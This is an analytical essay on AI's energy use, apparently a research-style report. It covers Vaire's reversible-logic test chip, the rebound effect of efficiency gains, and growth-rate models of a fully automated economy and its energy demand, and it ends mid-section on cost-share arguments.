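Vaire Computing, a start-up in London, has built a test chip called Ice River that combines reversible logic with an adiabatic power supply. In an August 2025 test, it used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*.

Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives "energy-recovery factors" of 1.41 for an adder and 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors, at 500 MHz. If the factor is an ordinary circuit's energy divided by Ice River's, the capacitors saved 44% and the adder saved 29%, which matches the Science News figure. The numbers appear to be Vaire's own. Nobody had independently verified the company's earlier claim that it could halve the electricity used for many computations when Kahn (2025) reported it.

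The chip is much simpler than an AI accelerator. Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe that its logic was deliberately simple and unoptimised, consisting of adders and shift registers, which move bits along a row. Vaire intends a second chip to compete with ordinary circuits on power, speed and size.

Vaire's targets are much more ambitious than its results. FirstPrinciples reports that Vaire plans to have a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028, and Fanatical Futurist (2025) puts a 4,000-fold improvement 10 to 15 years away. Vaire states a "deep belief that all computation will be reversible in 15 years". The factor of 1.41 measured on an adder is very weak evidence that a processor could improve by a factor of 4,000.

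Simulations show larger savings than Ice River achieved, but far below 4,000-fold. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) modelled a 2-bit multiplier, a 4-bit comparator and several basic gates, and found savings of up to about fivefold over ordinary CMOS. The largest savings came at low speed and high voltage, where ordinary CMOS is least efficient. One basic gate scored best on a combined measure of energy and delay at 7.94 GHz. If the delay in that measure is one clock period, the gate used about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per cycle, which is 34,000 times the Landauer limit.

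*Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) modelled a circuit that reused 29/30 of its energy from one clock cycle to the next, which would be a 30-fold saving if real hardware could match it.

### The case against reversible chips

The power supply is another difficulty, besides leakage and the price of extra chips. It has to raise and lower the voltage smoothly, in step with the logic, and recover the charge with little loss. Different data draw different amounts of charge, which disturbs the voltage cycle. The kinetic-inductor design needs resistors to damp these disturbances, which turn some of the energy into heat. However, a realistic supply need not eliminate the savings, since in the 16-nanometre simulations it changed the energy of a basic gate by less than 2% at 3 GHz.

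Another objection to reversible computing concerns errors. Landauer argued that the energy losses in ordinary circuits are useful because they pull every slightly weak or strong signal back to a standard 0 or 1. Without them, small deviations would build up from one step to the next. A reversible computer would need to correct its errors, and correcting an error means erasing the information about what went wrong.

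The unavoidable heat from correcting errors is tiny if errors are rare. With one error per million gates, each gate produces about 0.00002 bits of information to erase, which releases at least 6 × 10⁻²⁶ joules. The practical burden is the extra gates and memory needed to find and fix the errors. Nobody has built a large reversible processor, so the number needed has not been measured at that scale.

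Reversible circuits also need more hardware for the same calculation, even before they are slowed down. They need blank bits to write on and wires to carry the leftover results, and undoing those results takes time. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University who found Vaire's result exciting, told Science News that the technology would take a long time to become mainstream.

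### Watts per brain at each limit

The table below multiplies each energy per operation by 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's estimate of the computing speed needed to match a brain, to get the power required. The last column assumes 3.7 billion AI workers that share chips, each using them for 2,000 hours a year. All figures assume chips run at peak speed and exclude cooling.

| Basis | Energy per 8-bit operation | Power per brain's worth of computing | Power for 3.7 billion workers |
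|---|---|---|---|
| Server in *The AI Industrial Explosion* | 4 × 10⁻¹³ J | 400 W | 340 GW |
| Arithmetic free, memory as now, 100 requests per reading | 2 × 10⁻¹³ J | 200 W | 170 GW |
| CMOS limit, central estimate (Ho and colleagues) | 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ J | 0.85 W | 0.7 GW |
| Vaire's 4,000-fold target, applied to the server | 10⁻¹⁶ J | 0.1 W | 0.08 GW |
| Landauer limit, 12,000 erasures per operation | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ J | 0.03 W | 0.03 GW |
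| Landauer limit, 120 erasures per operation | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ J | 0.0003 W | 0.0003 GW |
| Landauer limit, one erasure per operation | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J | 0.000003 W | 2.4 kW |

If each operation took only the energy of one erasure, the entire workforce would run on slightly more power than a kettle draws, a figure too low to use for planning. Reversible computing has no fixed minimum energy per operation. The energy depends on how slowly the chips run and how many chips people are willing to build.

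At the CMOS limit, ordinary chips could in principle do a brain's worth of arithmetic on 0.85 W, well below the 20 W that a brain uses. But memory that improved only tenfold would still add 20 W at the same batch size. If matching a brain takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's plausible range, the CMOS limit for arithmetic alone rises to 85 W.

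## Would better efficiency lower total energy use?

Better efficiency probably won't lower total energy use while AI is spreading. Energy use falls only if efficiency improves faster than the amount of work grows, and lately the work has grown faster. The IEA estimates that the energy used per AI task has dropped at least tenfold a year, yet data centres built for AI used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Better chips and software would reduce the total if people ran out of new work to give AI, but nobody knows when that might happen.

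### How fast is efficiency improving?

Chips do more operations per joule each year, and better models need fewer operations for the same result.

Spencer and Singh (2026), in the IEA special report *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, estimate that the performance per watt of leading accelerators has risen by roughly 30–40% a year over the past decade, and say this growth is gradually slowing. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that efficiency doubles every two years, while an older Epoch AI analysis found that it doubles every three years, or grows 26% a year.

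The software figures are less certain. Research cited by Spencer and Singh found that the computation needed to reach a given level of language performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain per year. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates a gain of only 1.6-fold per year when model size and the amount of data are fixed. Both estimates are based on the training of models, so they are an imperfect guide to the energy needed to run them.

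Multiplying the two high figures gives a fourfold improvement per year, and multiplying the two low ones gives twofold. Measured energy per prompt has fallen much faster, with Google reporting a 33-fold drop over the 12 months to May 2025. Some of that probably came from one-time gains, such as filling half-empty servers, so a tenfold yearly improvement is unlikely to last.

### When does efficiency save energy?

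Let $W$ be the work that people ask of AI in a year and $\eta$ the work it does per joule. Then

$$E = \frac{W}{\eta}$$

and $E$ falls only if $\eta$ grows faster than $W$. If efficiency merely doubled in 2025, a 50% rise in electricity use means that the work tripled. If efficiency rose tenfold, the work grew 15-fold. (These figures treat all the electricity as if it went on running models, though some of it went on training.)

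Efficiency can itself make $W$ grow, by lowering the price. The price elasticity of demand, $\varepsilon$, is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If electricity were the only cost of AI, and the elasticity stayed constant, energy use would follow

$$E \propto \eta^{\,\varepsilon - 1}$$

Suppose efficiency doubles and the price of each unit of work halves. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, people buy 1.41 times as much work, but each unit takes half the energy, so total energy use falls by 29%. If the elasticity is 1.5, they buy 2.83 times as much and energy use rises by 41%. If it is exactly 1, energy use stays the same.

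Economists call this the rebound effect and measure it as the percentage of the expected saving that does not occur (*The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles*, 2025). A rebound above 100% means that energy use went up. The expected saving in the example is 50%, so the rebound is 41% in the first case and 183% in the second.

But electricity makes up only about 7% of the price of AI in the token model used earlier for the AI workforce, so doubling efficiency cuts the price by just 3.5%. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, people use 5.5% more AI and energy use falls by 47%. A small efficiency improvement would raise energy use only if the elasticity were above 14.

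This reassuring result holds for improvements that save only electricity, such as better cooling. A model that needs half as many operations also needs half the chip time. This halves most of the cost of running it, so the simple example is more accurate in that case.

New chips can have an even stronger effect, because they also get cheaper. Epoch AI's older analysis found that operations per dollar doubled every 2.1 years and operations per joule every 3.0 years. If the price of AI follows the price of hardware, energy use rises whenever

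$$\varepsilon > \frac{2.1}{3.0} = 0.7$$

With the newer figure of two years for operations per joule, the threshold is 1.05. So an elasticity near 1 could go either way.

### Steam, light and tokens

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased coal use, because cheaper power made engines worth using for more jobs. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) gives improved efficiency and elastic demand for the product as the two conditions for such a direct rebound. Steam engines favoured a rebound more than AI does, because fuel was a much larger part of their running cost than electricity is of AI's.

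Lighting is the other standard example. An LED gives several hundred times as much light per watt as a candle flame, but lighting still takes 8% of American electricity, by Ostrovsky's figures. People now light whole streets and office blocks. Rising populations and incomes would have increased the use of coal and light anyway, so efficiency doesn't account for all of the growth. Demand for light can also level off, since someone whose kitchen is already bright enough won't add lamps just because LEDs are cheap.

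Estimates of the rebound across whole economies vary widely. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* cites a simulation in which a 5% improvement in energy efficiency in every sector led to a rebound of 30% in the short run and 50% in the long run. A similar simulation for Spain found a long-run rebound of 87%. In both cases, efficiency still saved some energy.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best direct evidence for AI. It uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy tokens from many companies, and compares how much of the same open model each company sold as prices changed from day to day. Its preferred estimate of the price elasticity of demand is 1.11, and the standard error implies a range of about 0.7 to 1.5.

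The elasticity for the whole market should be lower than for a single seller. When one seller cuts its price, some of its new customers come from other sellers, and OpenRouter's software steers requests towards cheap sellers. Demirer and colleagues therefore doubt that price cuts raise total spending in the short run. They don't rule out an increase in the long run, because firms may take years to decide how to use a cheaper technology.

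OpenRouter's customers mostly used efficiency gains to get better answers rather than to cut their bills. The price of using a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell about 1,000-fold in two years. But the average price these customers paid per token stayed roughly constant during 2025, as they moved to more capable models.

Energy use per task has also risen. Spencer and Singh estimate that one mid-sized model uses 0.05 Wh to write a short text and about 50 Wh to carry out an agentic task of four to six steps with long reasoning. Both figures count only the accelerators. Efficiency would have to improve tenfold a year for three years to cancel that thousandfold increase.

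Ten billion chatbot queries a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches, would take 3.6 TWh a year at a generous 1 Wh each. The same number of the 50 Wh tasks would take 180 TWh a year for the accelerators alone. Accelerators account for about 40% of an AI data centre's power, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, so the total would be around 460 TWh, nearly as much as all data centres use now. The databases and ordinary servers that agents use, which Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* describes as part of the same workload, could raise the total further.

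Agents also weaken the comparison with lighting. The time people spend typing and reading limits how much they use a chatbot, but agents can run all night without anyone waiting for the answer. Demand for AI would then saturate only if the work ran out or was no longer worth its price.

It is hard to say how much of this growth is rebound. *Expert Assessment* (2025) reports Meta's finding that its electricity demand for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains because the gains encouraged new uses. But demand has also grown because models can now do jobs they couldn't do before at any price. The two causes overlap, since an agent that rereads millions of tokens to do one of these jobs makes sense only when tokens are cheap.

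### The years when efficiency kept up

There is a good precedent for efficiency limiting growth in energy use. In 1999 the American coal industry claimed that information technology would need half the country's electricity by 2020. According to *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (Lovins, 2025), utilities and investors built hundreds of power plants that nobody needed. In 2023 data centres used 4.4% of US electricity.

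Before the chatbot boom, the workload of the world's data centres rose by 340% while their energy use rose by 20–70%, according to *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026). Energy use per unit of work therefore fell by 61–73%.

That period ended around 2017. Data-centre electricity use has grown 12% a year since then, more than four times as fast as total electricity use, according to Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape*. At that rate, the 415 TWh used in 2024 implies about 190 TWh in 2017. The faster growth began five years before ChatGPT was released, so generative AI can't have started it, though growth rose to 17% in 2025.

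Some of the earlier savings are no longer available. Older data centres use 1.5 to 1.7 joules for every joule that reaches the computers, and the best large ones use 1.1 to 1.2. Moving work from a centre at 1.6 to one at 1.2 saves a quarter of the energy. A centre already at 1.15 could save at most another 13%, even if its cooling and power supply used no energy.

Lovins is right that forecasters still overestimate demand. Brookings cites an estimate that data centres' electricity use could approach 1,050 TWh by 2026, but it would have to more than double in one year from the IEA's figure of 485 TWh for 2025. However, Lovins also wrote in May 2025 that AI-driven growth in electricity demand had "scarcely yet emerged from the noise", and AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity that year than in 2024.

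### A model that runs to mid-century

In *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026) at the Korean university KAIST modeled how efficiency and demand might develop over decades in the United States. They added an AI computing sector to the Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM), which simulates energy and land markets and the resulting emissions.

The new sector sells computation, measured in FLOP, and its electricity use is the number of FLOP multiplied by the energy per FLOP. In the main runs, demand for computation rises by 2.5% when income rises by 1%, and by 0.7% when the price falls by 1%. The percentages in the last three rows of the table come from the workshop version of *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*.

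| Scenario | Energy per operation | US electricity use by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Frozen | 420 TWh in 2030, 830 TWh in 2050 (about 10% of the US total) |
| Slow | Efficiency rises about 180% a decade | Somewhat below the baseline |
| Rapid | Efficiency doubles every 2.34 years until 2035, then levels off | "Implausibly low" |
| Income elasticity of 3.5 | Frozen | 146% above the baseline, or about 2,000 TWh in 2050 |
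| Income elasticity of 1.6 | Frozen | 56% below the baseline, or about 370 TWh in 2050 |
| Price elasticity from 0.2 to 1.2 | Frozen | Within 5% of the baseline |

Kim and colleagues conclude that income affects demand much more than price does, but their test of price is weak. It holds the energy used per operation fixed, so there is little reason for the price of computation to fall and little price change for demand to respond to. The small effect they find is therefore almost no evidence about rebound.

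In the Rapid scenario, energy efficiency doubles every 2.34 years, or improves 34% a year, which is the current trend for accelerators. If continuing that trend for a decade gives an implausibly low result, the assumed growth in demand is probably too low. With energy per operation held constant, electricity use grows in proportion to the number of operations, so computation only doubles between 2030 and 2050, or grows 3.5% a year. Better software appears only as a reason to choose a lower growth rate for FLOP.

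That slow growth follows from how the model treats the economy. With an income elasticity of 2.5, growth of 3.5% a year in computation implies that income grows by about 1.4% a year. GCAM is a partial-equilibrium model, which means it balances supply and demand in some markets while taking the growth of the whole economy as given, so AI can use electricity in the model but can't raise incomes.

Suppose instead that AI raised income growth to 10% a year. At the same elasticity, demand for computation would grow by 27% a year and rise 117-fold between 2030 and 2050. With frozen efficiency, the 420 TWh would become 49,000 TWh, about 1.5 times the electricity the world generates today. Nobody has measured the elasticity at such growth rates, so this is only an illustration. Efficiency gains of 34% a year would outpace that growth in demand, but the Slow scenario's 11% would not. If efficiency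 improved by 30–40% a year, ordinary chips would exhaust the remaining 170- to 330-fold improvement estimated earlier within 15 to 22 years. After that, efficiency gains in these chips could no longer offset growth in the number of operations.

Even more modest growth could raise energy use. The IEA estimates that an AI-driven boost to the economy could increase world energy demand by 1–4% in 2035. That is 0.2 to 0.8 TW at today's demand of 20 TW, compared with 0.14 TW for data centres in 2035 in the IEA's older base case. The extra goods and travel that people buy could therefore require more energy than the data centres. The IEA also estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save 13 EJ a year elsewhere by 2035, or 0.4 TW. These estimates are early, and Koomey and Masanet say in *Understanding AI Energy Use* that researchers have barely begun to understand these effects. The IEA's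 estimate of the extra demand from growth is low partly because it expects most of the boost to be in knowledge-intensive services, which need little energy per dollar.

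## How fast would a fully automated economy grow, and how much energy would it use?

An economy in which machines did all the work could probably double in size every one to four years with today's production methods. At that pace, world energy use would rise from 20 TW to 100 TW in about three to eight years if it grew as fast as output, or six to sixteen years if it grew half as fast. Most economists expect far slower growth, mainly because they doubt that machines will take over every task.

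Growth rates here are continuously compounded. At a rate of 0.59 a year, output grows 80% in a year and doubles in 1.2 years (0.693 divided by the rate).

### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), presented as a rough research note, describes how growth could speed up once robots and factories can build more robots and factories without human labour. It divides the process into three stages: AI-directed human labour, fully autonomous robot factories, and nanotechnology.

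In the first stage, AI can do office work but doesn't yet have good robots, so it directs people instead. Cameras and other sensors let it follow manual workers, advise them in real time and reorganise whole factories. The note estimates that better guidance would double each worker's output, better-run firms would triple it, and moving office workers into manual jobs would double it again. Together, these changes would multiply output by 12, which the note rounds to 10.

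The threefold gain from better firms may be too high. *The AI Industrial Explosion* cites US data in which a plant at the 90th percentile of its industry makes only about 50% more per unit of input than the average plant, and estimates that AI could close about a third of the productivity gap between plants. The threefold and 50% figures may measure different things, since a firm can also raise output per worker by buying more machines. The tenfold estimate also leaves out materials and energy. Ten times as much physical output would need about 200 TW if energy use rose in proportion, and giving workers better instructions would not supply that power.

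In the second stage, robots replace the people. A network of factories, rather than any single robot, would reproduce itself by making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. Forethought estimates the first doubling time in two ways. US manufacturing adds $2.60 of value a year for every $5.40 of physical capital, so it could replace its own capital in about two years. A robot that worked day and night at twice the average worker's pace would earn about $240,000 a year and cost perhaps $100,000, so it would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories for the robots would lengthen that to one or two years. Better management by AI could shorten both estimates, and Forethought settles on roughly a year. By comparison, the world's stock of robots last doubled in six years.

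The third stage relies on very small machines, because small things are quicker to build. Some bacteria double their numbers in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar consider days or weeks a reasonable limit on how quickly machines could double if they had to rebuild a whole economy.

Their argument for shrinking doubling times uses learning curves. If experience makes robots twice as easy to build, the same factories turn out twice as many and the growth rate doubles. In the economy as a whole, costs halve after production has doubled about three times. If the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, and the three after that take three months each. The total never exceeds

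$$3 \times \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots\right) = 6 \text{ years}$$

however many doublings there are. Thirty doublings would leave a doubling time of under nine hours, so the sum must fail at some point. It also assumes that learning curves hold over a billionfold increase in production. A single kind of equipment that was slow to improve could hold back all the others.

Forethought estimates that the Earth could support 10¹⁴ humanoid robots, roughly thirty doublings from today's 100,000 or so. At 100 W each, they would use 10,000 TW, which is 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth and 500 times the world's present energy use. This doesn't include the energy used by the mines, smelters and data centres that the robots would need.

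### Calculating the maximum growth rate

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) starts from government statistics instead of learning curves. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also wrote the longer *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He assumes machines can do all the work but production methods otherwise stay the same.

His calculation uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. The entries for aluminium smelting, for example, include the electricity, ore and machining that smelters use. The US government surveys businesses every five years to compile its tables, and the latest detailed set covers about 400 industries in 2017. Companion tables record the buildings and equipment that each industry owns. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to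 project American steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. A simple example has two industries, machines and electricity. A factory needs $1 of equipment and uses 10 cents of electricity for every $1 of machines it makes in a year. A power station needs $5 of equipment for every $1 of electricity it sells in a year. A tenth of all equipment wears out each year, and robots provide free labor.

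If the factories make $100 billion of machines a year, they use $10 billion of electricity. The economy then has $100 billion of equipment in factories and $50 billion in power stations. Replacing worn-out equipment takes $15 billion of the new machines, and the other $85 billion can expand the stock:

$$\lambda = \frac{100 - 15}{150} \approx 0.57 \text{ a year}$$

This economy doubles in 1.2 years. If power stations needed twice as much equipment, the stock would be $200 billion, replacement would take $20 billion, and the growth rate would fall to 80/200, or 0.40 a year.

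For hundreds of industries the same balance becomes

$$(I - A - D)\,x = \lambda B\,x$$

where $x$ lists each industry's yearly output and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves $x$ unchanged. $A$ contains the goods that industries use up, $D$ the replacements for worn-out capital, and $B$ the capital needed per dollar of yearly output. The left side is what remains after running costs and replacements, and the right side is what growth requires. Only one value of $\lambda$ allows positive output in every industry, and this is the Von Neumann growth rate.

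### How costs and delays slow growth

*The AI Industrial Explosion* adds costs one at a time. "Emergency staffing" means plants run around the clock, as in wartime, with realistic stops for maintenance.

| Assumption added | Growth rate, current hours | Growth rate, emergency staffing | Growth rate, no downtime | Doubling time, emergency staffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 | 0.8 years |
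| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 0.9 years |
| More expensive mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 1.0 years |
| Delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 1.2 years |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 2.2 years |

Machine labour costs little in this calculation. Robot factories and data centres make up just under 2% of output in the fastest-growing economy. If robots cost ten times as much and each worker's job took ten times as much computing, the rate at emergency staffing would fall from 0.79 to 0.46.

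The mining step doubles the capital that mines and wells need, because growth uses up the best deposits. Copper mines now dig ore that averages about 0.5% copper. Doubling the world's stock of equipment would mean mining ore with as little as about 0.37%.

Delays slow growth because a factory produces nothing until it is finished. The calculation assumes average waits of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. With average waits of six months for equipment and two years for buildings, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.46, even without the extra mining costs.

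The consumption step uses a standard economic rule for how much a society should save:

$$g = \frac{\lambda - \rho}{\theta}$$

Here $\rho$ is the rate at which people discount future consumption, and $\theta$ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The published results fit $\rho = 0.1$ and $\theta = 1.5$. These values reduce 0.59 to about 0.33, close to the 0.32 in the table. The economy would still reinvest over half of what it could, far more than is usual today. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest replacing worn-out capital.

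Other data and methods give similar rates. For 16 rich countries with usable figures, the free-labour rate runs from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a standard growth model with no new technology. It finds that if an AI worker costs $15,000, saving a fifth of output is enough for growth above 30% a year. At 30%, output doubles in 2.6 years.

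The rate could also be higher. Today's factories use expensive machines to save expensive labour, but if robots made labour cheap, factories would use more labour and less machinery. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers might suit a robot economy better than a modern one with five workers and more equipment. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the maximum growth rate at 1 to 2 per year if production methods are chosen again to suit cheap labour, which means doubling every four to eight months. The more aggressive estimates combine production methods from different decades, and nobody has shown that those methods would work together.

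In comments on a copy of the analysis, *AI Industrial Takeoff*, readers questioned whether chip factories could expand this fast. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital required, but he hadn't studied them in detail and acknowledged that he might have missed a bottleneck because his industry categories were broad.

These rates assume an economy that already has the right mix of industries, whereas today's makes too few machines and too many consumer goods. *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the transition while keeping consumption from falling below today's level, and finds that energy output takes about four to five years to double the first time. With half of output reinvested and half-year delays, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3.

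### Growth with different energy sources

Switching away from fossil fuels slows growth because solar farms with batteries and nuclear plants need more capital than fossil power stations for the same output. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates growth rates with each source in turn supplying all energy, using cost projections for 2030. These rates include labour costs at emergency staffing levels, but not delays or consumption.

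| Energy source | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil baseline | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Solar without storage | 0.68 | 1.0 years |
| Wind | 0.65 | 1.1 years |
| Fossil, oil and gas five times as expensive | 0.58 | 1.2 years |
| Nuclear | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.45 | 1.5 years |

Fossil fuels couldn't sustain this growth for long. The world has about 1,500 billion barrels of recoverable oil left. Doubling the world's capital would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and an economy five times its present size would need at least 2,500 billion. Gas would last until the economy was perhaps eight to ten times its present size. Coal would last longer, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate.

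The solar figure is probably too high for current panels and batteries, because four hours of storage won't power a factory through the night. Binder agreed with a reader who raised this. Solar systems designed for rapid growth might need far less energy and material, though. The nuclear figure leaves out construction delays, which are a particular problem for large reactors.

The main result of 0.59 seems to be based on a much easier energy transition than the one in this table. Its mining step, which is also supposed to cover the switch to renewable power, lowers the rate only to 0.70, well above the 0.45 for solar with batteries. Applying roughly the same delays to 0.45 gives about 0.40, and the same saving rule lowers that to 0.20. An economy running on today's kind of solar panels and batteries would then double about every 3.5 years instead of every 2.2.

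### From economic growth to energy use

Energy intensity, the energy used per unit of economic output, is roughly 5 megajoules per dollar worldwide. According to the Energy Institute's figures, it fell 57% over the past 75 years, about 1.1% a year. Engines and power stations became more efficient, and people spent more of their income on services that need little energy.

A fully automated economy growing as fast as possible would shift the other way, towards heavy industry. These are the shares of output in *The AI Industrial Explosion*:

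| Industry | Share of US output now | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |

Making metals takes a great deal of energy. Smelting a tonne of aluminium uses about 15,000 kWh of electricity. If the metal sells for $2,500 a tonne, smelting uses 22 megajoules per dollar, more than four times the world average, even before counting losses in power stations. An hour of legal advice at the same price uses very little energy.

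For industries producing capital goods in general, the analysis assumes 1.5 to 2 times the average energy per dollar. If the whole economy moved to that level, it would undo 36 to 61 years of the historical decline in energy per dollar. The increase would happen only once, while the mix of industries changed. Replacing engines and boilers with electric equipment would lower energy per dollar, also only once.

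After that, energy use would grow as fast as output unless production methods improved, because every industry grows at the same rate in the Von Neumann calculation. For energy use to grow half as fast as output, energy intensity (energy used per unit of output) would have to fall by 29% every time output doubled. In the past it fell by about 20% per doubling, even though each doubling took around 20 years. Some heavy industries also have limited room to improve. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy that chemistry allows, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Assuming that energy use grows half as fast as output is therefore optimistic for an economy that mostly builds machines, but reasonable if the economy later turns to services.

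If output doubles every $T$ years and energy use grows at a fraction $f$ of the rate of output, the time to go from 20 TW to a level $P$ is

$$t = \frac{T}{f}\,\log_2\frac{P}{20 \text{ TW}}$$

Reaching 100 TW takes 2.3 doublings of energy use, and reaching 1 PW takes 5.6.

| Doubling time of output | 100 TW, energy as fast as output | 1 PW, energy as fast as output | 100 TW, energy half as fast | 1 PW, energy half as fast |
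|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months (methods chosen for cheap labour) | 1.2 years | 2.8 years | 2.3 years | 5.6 years |
| 1.2 years (emergency staffing, with delays) | 2.8 years | 6.8 years | 5.6 years | 14 years |
| 2.2 years (with consumption as well) | 5.1 years | 12 years | 10 years | 25 years |
| 3.5 years (solar and batteries, with consumption) | 8.1 years | 20 years | 16 years | 40 years |
| 5.7 years (13% growth a year) | 13 years | 32 years | 26 years | 64 years |
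| 28 years (2.5% growth a year) | 65 years | 158 years | 130 years | 316 years |

The table leaves out the slow start. If the first doubling took 4.3 years and each later one took 2.3, energy use would reach 100 TW about seven years after full automation and 1 PW after about 15. The table also doesn't account for whether anyone could supply a petawatt, or for the heat it would release. For comparison, Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth* extends the current trend in energy use to 200 TW in 2125. On that trend, energy use would reach 100 TW around 2095.

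### The case for slower growth

The 2.5% growth rate in the last row comes from Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. Their model treats production as a chain of tasks, in which the scarcest tasks limit the total:

$$Y = \left(\sum_i Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

$Y_i$ is the amount of task $i$ done, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another. Jones and Tonetti assume $\sigma$ is well below 1. With two tasks and $\sigma = 0.5$, one unit of each task gives an output of 0.5, and an unlimited amount of the first task raises this only to 1. A machine that could do unlimited amounts of half the tasks would therefore only double output.

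If automation continues as it has in American business since 1950, growth in Jones and Tonetti's model reaches 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth accelerates until output becomes infinite around 2060. The 13% in the table also comes from their work. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reports it as the growth rate in 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, but predicts at least 30% by then because automation could come sooner. Jones and Tonetti's paper is preliminary, and they used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over each year, a step they call "heroic".

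*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that growth won't speed up until machines have taken over the vast majority of these weak links. Some of the last ones may be in manual work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that human labour persists even with unlimited computing if one essential physical task cannot be automated.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that a forecast of slow growth is a forecast that full automation won't happen. This is a fair reading of Jones and Tonetti, since growth in their model explodes once the last weak links disappear. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't Be Missed*, also finds that if computers can do all valuable work, the economy automates every bottleneck and grows as fast as its computing power. But this argument doesn't make full automation any more likely. The person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*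 (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that his work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little information about how likely it is. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

Partial automation could still raise energy use a great deal. If people had to do one task in 20, Binder argues, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. Energy use would then reach 400 TW if it rose in proportion. The argument assumes that those workers can learn the remaining task, which is doubtful for a task like brain surgery.

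Estimates disagree partly because economists usually forecast GDP, while Binder calculates physical output. If factories made 100 times as many goods and sold each for a hundredth of the price, spending on goods wouldn't change, but the factories would need enough energy to make 100 times as many. Services that still relied on people would also take up a growing share of spending, an effect called Baumol's cost disease. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that physical growth could be large despite this effect. Energy use could therefore grow substantially even if GDP grew modestly.

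Regulation could slow growth even if machines could do everything. Erdil and Besiroglu think that preventing explosive growth would generally take lasting cooperation between countries, which may not be feasible because a country could profit so much by not cooperating. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses a simplified model in which putting 13% of GDP a year into a self-reproducing robot sector doubles the economy in about five years, and even 0.1% doubles it in about twelve. But a government that wanted to limit growth could also restrict land, mining or grid connections, which are much harder to hide than software.

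Another objection is that limited demand would hold back growth. A reader of *AI Industrial Takeoff* asked who would buy a car every other day. Other readers answered that an arms race has no natural limit, and that owners could keep building factories for their own purposes. Ordinary consumption could absorb the first few doublings without either. Binder estimates that giving everyone a wealthy American's living standard would take more than ten times today's physical output. Even if the world's 8.2 billion people used only as much energy as the average American, 270 gigajoules a year each, they would use 70 TW. Lack of demand is therefore unlikely to stop energy use from tripling, but ordinary consumption alone might not take it to a petawatt.

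## Is energy a minor cost or the input that limits growth?

Energy is a minor cost today, and a small shortage would do little harm. But energy could still limit the growth of an automated economy if machines multiplied much faster than the power stations that run them. That depends mainly on how quickly the energy industry can expand, and energy's present share of costs is a poor guide to that.

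### The cost-share argument

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten showed that if a producer becomes 1% more productive, total output rises by 1% multiplied by that producer's sales as a share of GDP.

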